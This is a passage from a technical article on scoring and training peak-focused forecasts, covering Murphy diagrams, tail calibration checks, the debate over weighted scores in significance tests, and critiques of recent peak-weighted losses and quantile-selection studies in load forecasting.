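The choice of 900 is partly arbitrary, and another threshold might change the ranking. A Murphy diagram avoids the choice by showing all thresholds at once. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, proved that every consistent score for a quantile is a weighted sum of elementary scores, one for each threshold θ. The elementary score is

- 1 − τ if the forecast is above θ but the outcome is not,
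- τ if the outcome is above θ but the forecast is not, and
- 0 if both are on the same side.

Ehm and colleagues explain these scores with a bet, and hiring a standby generator works the same way. Suppose the generator costs $1,000 to hire and prevents a loss of $10,000 if demand exceeds θ. It is worth hiring if demand has more than a 10% chance of exceeding θ, which means the 90% quantile is above θ. Hiring it needlessly wastes $1,000, and failing to hire it when it is needed costs $9,000 more than hiring it would have. These two amounts are proportional to the elementary scores of 0.1 and 0.9.

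The diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary score against the threshold θ. The area under the whole curve is the average pinball loss, and the area to the right of 900 is the average loss with g(z) = max(z, 900). If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster does at least as well under every consistent score. With real data, we need to check only finitely many thresholds, because the curves change only where θ equals a forecast or an outcome.

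The table gives three points on the diagram for three imaginary forecasters of the 90% quantile from earlier sections. The second forecaster knows μ but sets her quantile too low.

| Threshold θ | Informed (μ + 1.28) | Too low (μ + 0.52) | Climatological (1.81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.071 |

The informed forecaster has the lowest score at every threshold. This follows from a general result, which Ehm and colleagues cite, that an ideal forecaster who knows more does at least as well under every consistent score. The other two have almost the same average pinball loss, 0.243 and 0.248, but their curves cross at a threshold just above 1. The forecaster who knows μ is much more useful for a decision that depends on whether the outcome exceeds 2, despite her poor coverage, while the climatological forecaster is better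 for one that depends on whether it exceeds 0.

Curves for real forecasts often cross, so a user should look at the thresholds that matter for her decisions. Ehm and colleagues also plot the difference between two curves with a 95% confidence band. The band applies to each threshold separately, so someone who searches the whole diagram for a significant difference may find one by chance.

### Calibration in the tail

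A forecaster can have a good threshold-weighted score and still misstate the risk of a peak, just as a low pinball loss doesn't prove calibration. With full distributions, two checks help:

1. **How often.** Add up the forecast probabilities of demand above 900 over all days, and compare the sum with the number of days when it happened. If the probabilities sum to 30 and demand topped 900 on 45 days, the forecasts understated the risk.
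2. **How far.** On the days when demand topped 900, find where the outcome fell within the part of the forecast distribution above 900.

Suppose a forecaster gave demand a 20% chance of exceeding 900 and a 5% chance of exceeding 1,000, and demand turned out to be 1,000. She had put a 15% chance on demand between 900 and 1,000, which is three quarters of the 20% above 900, so the value for that day is 0.75. If her distributions are correct, these values are uniform between 0 and 1, like ordinary PIT values.

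The second check selects days by their outcome but is still fair because it compares each outcome only with the part of the distribution above 900. Of the outcomes above 2, 52% exceed the informed forecaster's 90% quantile, but only 10% exceed the 90% quantile of the part of her forecast distribution above 2.

Neither check is enough alone. A forecaster who doubles the probability of every outcome above 900 passes the second check but fails the first. The climatological forecaster passes both, so even together the checks can't replace a score.

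For a single quantile, the natural check is coverage on days when the predicted quantile is above 900. Lerch and colleagues also suggest evaluating quantiles at extreme levels, such as 97.5% or 99%, though a quantile at an extreme level isn't necessarily a forecast of a peak.

### Do weighted scores make tests more powerful?

Weighted scores can stress peaks without rewarding exaggeration, but researchers disagree about whether they help to distinguish between two forecasters. Lerch and colleagues concluded that the benefit for significance tests is rather limited. One simulation drew outcomes from a normal distribution and used a Diebold–Mariano test to compare a forecast of that distribution with a heavier-tailed one. Weighting the tail gave no clear advantage over the ordinary logarithmic score.

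The Neyman–Pearson lemma partly explains this. When one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to all the data. The logarithmic score makes almost exactly this comparison, while a score that uses only the tail discards evidence.

Lerch and colleagues then tried weighting in a case that should have suited it, with 100 observations and forecasts that differed only for positive outcomes. Weighting helped when the true distribution had a light tail. With a heavy tail, raising the threshold made the tests less likely to favor the better forecast, and made some of them more likely to favor the worse one.

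This happens because the data may contain no outcome above a very high threshold. The score then depends only on how much probability each forecaster placed above it, and those who placed less score better. Suppose demand has a 1% chance of passing some level each summer. There is about a 90% chance that it will stay below that level for ten summers in a row, and a forecaster who called such demand impossible will then score better than one who gave the correct 1%.

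Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, replied that these simulations missed the purpose of weighting, which is to ignore errors that don't matter to the user. The forecasts in the second simulation were all correct for negative outcomes, so there were no errors for the weighting to ignore. In one of their own simulations, one forecast had the wrong left tail and the other had the wrong right tail. Unweighted scores couldn't separate the two because the errors were equally large. Scores weighted towards the right tail favored the forecast that was correct there.

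They also proved that the most powerful test that uses only the forecasts' behavior in the chosen region is based on the censored likelihood score. If the outcome is above the threshold, this score is the negative logarithm of the forecast density at that outcome. Otherwise, it is the negative logarithm of the forecast probability of staying below the threshold. The score therefore measures forecasts of both how often the outcome exceeds the threshold and by how much, while a related score, the conditional likelihood, measures only the second.

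Their example with real data compares forecasts of daily returns on Deutsche Bank shares over 1,525 days. One model assumes symmetric shocks and the other skewed shocks. The table gives Diebold–Mariano statistics, where a positive value favors the skewed model and values beyond ±1.96 are significant.

| Score | All returns | Losses of at least 1% | Gains of at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, with censoring for losses and gains | −0.39 | 2.38 | −1.33 |
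| CRPS, with threshold weights for losses and gains | −0.54 | 1.38 | −1.44 |

The models seem equally good on the overall scores, but the skewed model does better for large losses under the censored likelihood. Holzmann and Klar go too far in calling the symmetric model clearly superior for gains, since neither statistic for gains is significant. A single value of 2.38 is also modest evidence, because they ran many such tests.

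The two papers are compatible. A risk manager who wants to know which model is closer to the truth should use all the data, but if she cares only about large losses, an unweighted test may measure the wrong thing. In both cases, the threshold should be low enough for a reasonable number of outcomes to exceed it.

### Training losses that stress peaks

Developers also train forecasting models with weighted losses, and in many of these the weight depends on the outcome. *A New Loss Function for Enhancing Peak Prediction in Time Series Data* (2025) adds a penalty to the squared error when the outcome is above a threshold. For forecasts of nitrogen oxide emissions, the penalty was 2 times the squared error if the forecast was too low and 1.5 times if it was too high, so underestimating a peak counted three times as much as an error of the same size below the threshold.

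Under unweighted squared error, the best forecast is the mean. Suppose demand is 400 with a probability of 90% and 1,200 with a probability of 10%, so the mean is 480. If errors count three times as much when demand is 1,200, the best forecast rises to 600, which is neither the mean nor a stated quantile.

The paper reports better results both at peaks and overall on emissions, river flow and gold prices. For gold prices above $1,800, R² was −0.98 with squared error and 0.74 with the new loss. An R² of 1 is perfect, and a negative R² is worse than always predicting the average. But the Huber loss, which reduces the influence of large errors and gives peaks no extra weight, reached 0.76, so the improvement over squared error doesn't show that stressing peaks helped.

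Better overall accuracy is also surprising for a loss that biases the forecasts upward. The explanation may be that the model trained with squared error generally underestimated on the river data, so an upward bias could correct its forecasts. The new loss also had three settings to tune, while pinball and Huber loss had one each. The levels chosen for pinball loss were 0.7 or 0.8, and the resulting quantiles were then judged as if they were forecasts of the mean.

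Hari, Xin and colleagues (2026) are more open about the drawback in *Asymmetric Peak-Aware Loss for Peak-Critical Time Series Forecasting*. Their loss penalizes forecasting too low more heavily and gives extra weight to peaks within each forecast window. It improved accuracy at peaks in pedestrian and beach visitor counts, with what they call a "controllable trade-off with aggregate error". They also measure precision, which is low when a model raises too many false alarms. The heavier penalty alone would shift the forecast to a higher quantile, but the extra weight on observed peaks moves it to a level that varies from day to day.

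The distortion matters less when the outcome is easy to predict, because the chance of a peak is then close to 0% or 100%. The model in *PACT* (2026) calculates storm surges from reconstructed weather data, so it doesn't have to predict the storm. At the Battery station, adding terms for high values and steep slopes to the squared-error loss reduced the typical error on the highest 10% of values by 9%, and on the highest 1% by 11%. The combined loss gave the most balanced gains across the overall and peak measures. Such a loss is plausible for this use, but these results wouldn't carry over to forecasts made several days before a storm.

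The name of a loss can also be misleading. *PGTFT* (Lee and Kang, 2025) uses a "Peak-weighted Quantile Loss" to predict pedestrian congestion from 38 cameras in Anyang, South Korea. If such a loss weights errors by observed congestion, a model trained with it at the 90% level no longer predicts the 90% quantile. The paper's model had the lowest errors when links between streets were sparse. With denser links, it kept its advantage using the standard quantile loss, so extra weight on peaks wasn't always necessary.

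A developer can stress peaks and still keep the true quantile as the best forecast by using weights known in advance or a function g that is steeper at high values. Given enough data, all of these losses would lead to the same forecasts if the model could represent the true quantile on every day. When it can't, the choice of loss determines where the model makes its errors.

### Using a higher quantile as the point forecast

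A forecaster can select a higher quantile from a model that already predicts several, without changing the loss. *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to electricity demand one day ahead in Britain and Switzerland. It uses the 65% or 70% quantile of two AI models, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, as the single forecast. The tests cover 115 postal-code areas, 387 substations and 485 low-voltage feeders from March 2024 to February 2025.

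The quantile levels were chosen by comparing 11 quantiles on a separate validation set. For substations, Chronos-2's 65% quantile had an overall error 6.8% below that of the best model outside the Chronos family, while its 70% quantile only matched that model. The 70% quantile was chosen despite its larger overall error because its error in high-demand periods was 7.0% smaller.

The next table shows the results for feeders, with errors as a share of each feeder's recent high demand.

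| Model | Overall error | Error in high-demand periods |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 7 days | 0.091 | 0.199 |
| XGBoost | 0.117 | 0.173 |
| Chronos-2, 70% quantile | 0.094 | 0.138 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues report a 30.7% improvement for feeders at high demand, but that is relative to the seven-day average, the best competitor overall. XGBoost was better than the seven-day average at high demand, and the improvement relative to it is 20%.

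Neither figure measures how much better Chronos-2 is as a model. The study counts a period as high-demand if actual demand was at least 80% of a recent high, which automatically favors higher forecasts in those periods. Even the informed forecaster could gain this way, without learning anything new about demand, by reporting her 70% quantile instead of her median. Her average absolute error on outcomes above 2 would fall from 1.34 to 0.91, or by 32%, but her overall error would rise from 0.80 to 0.91.

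The competing models produced ordinary point forecasts, so they had no such advantage. It would be fairer to train XGBoost for the 70% quantile too, score both models with pinball loss at that level, and define high demand by the forecast. Chronos-2 may still do better, since its 70% quantile was far more accurate overall than XGBoost's forecast on feeders. In postal-code areas, it was the best model on both measures.

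This method preserves the meaning of the model's quantiles, whereas a loss weighted by the outcome would change it. The 70% quantile is still meant to cover 70% of outcomes, but the study doesn't report coverage, so we can't tell whether it did.

The right quantile level depends on costs. The 70% quantile makes sense if forecasting a megawatt too low costs about 2.3 times as much as forecasting a megawatt too high. A grid operator who knows her costs can calculate the level directly instead of searching for one that improves an error measure. If her costs justify a higher level in heatwaves, she should decide in advance what rule she will use for switching, and check coverage separately for each level.
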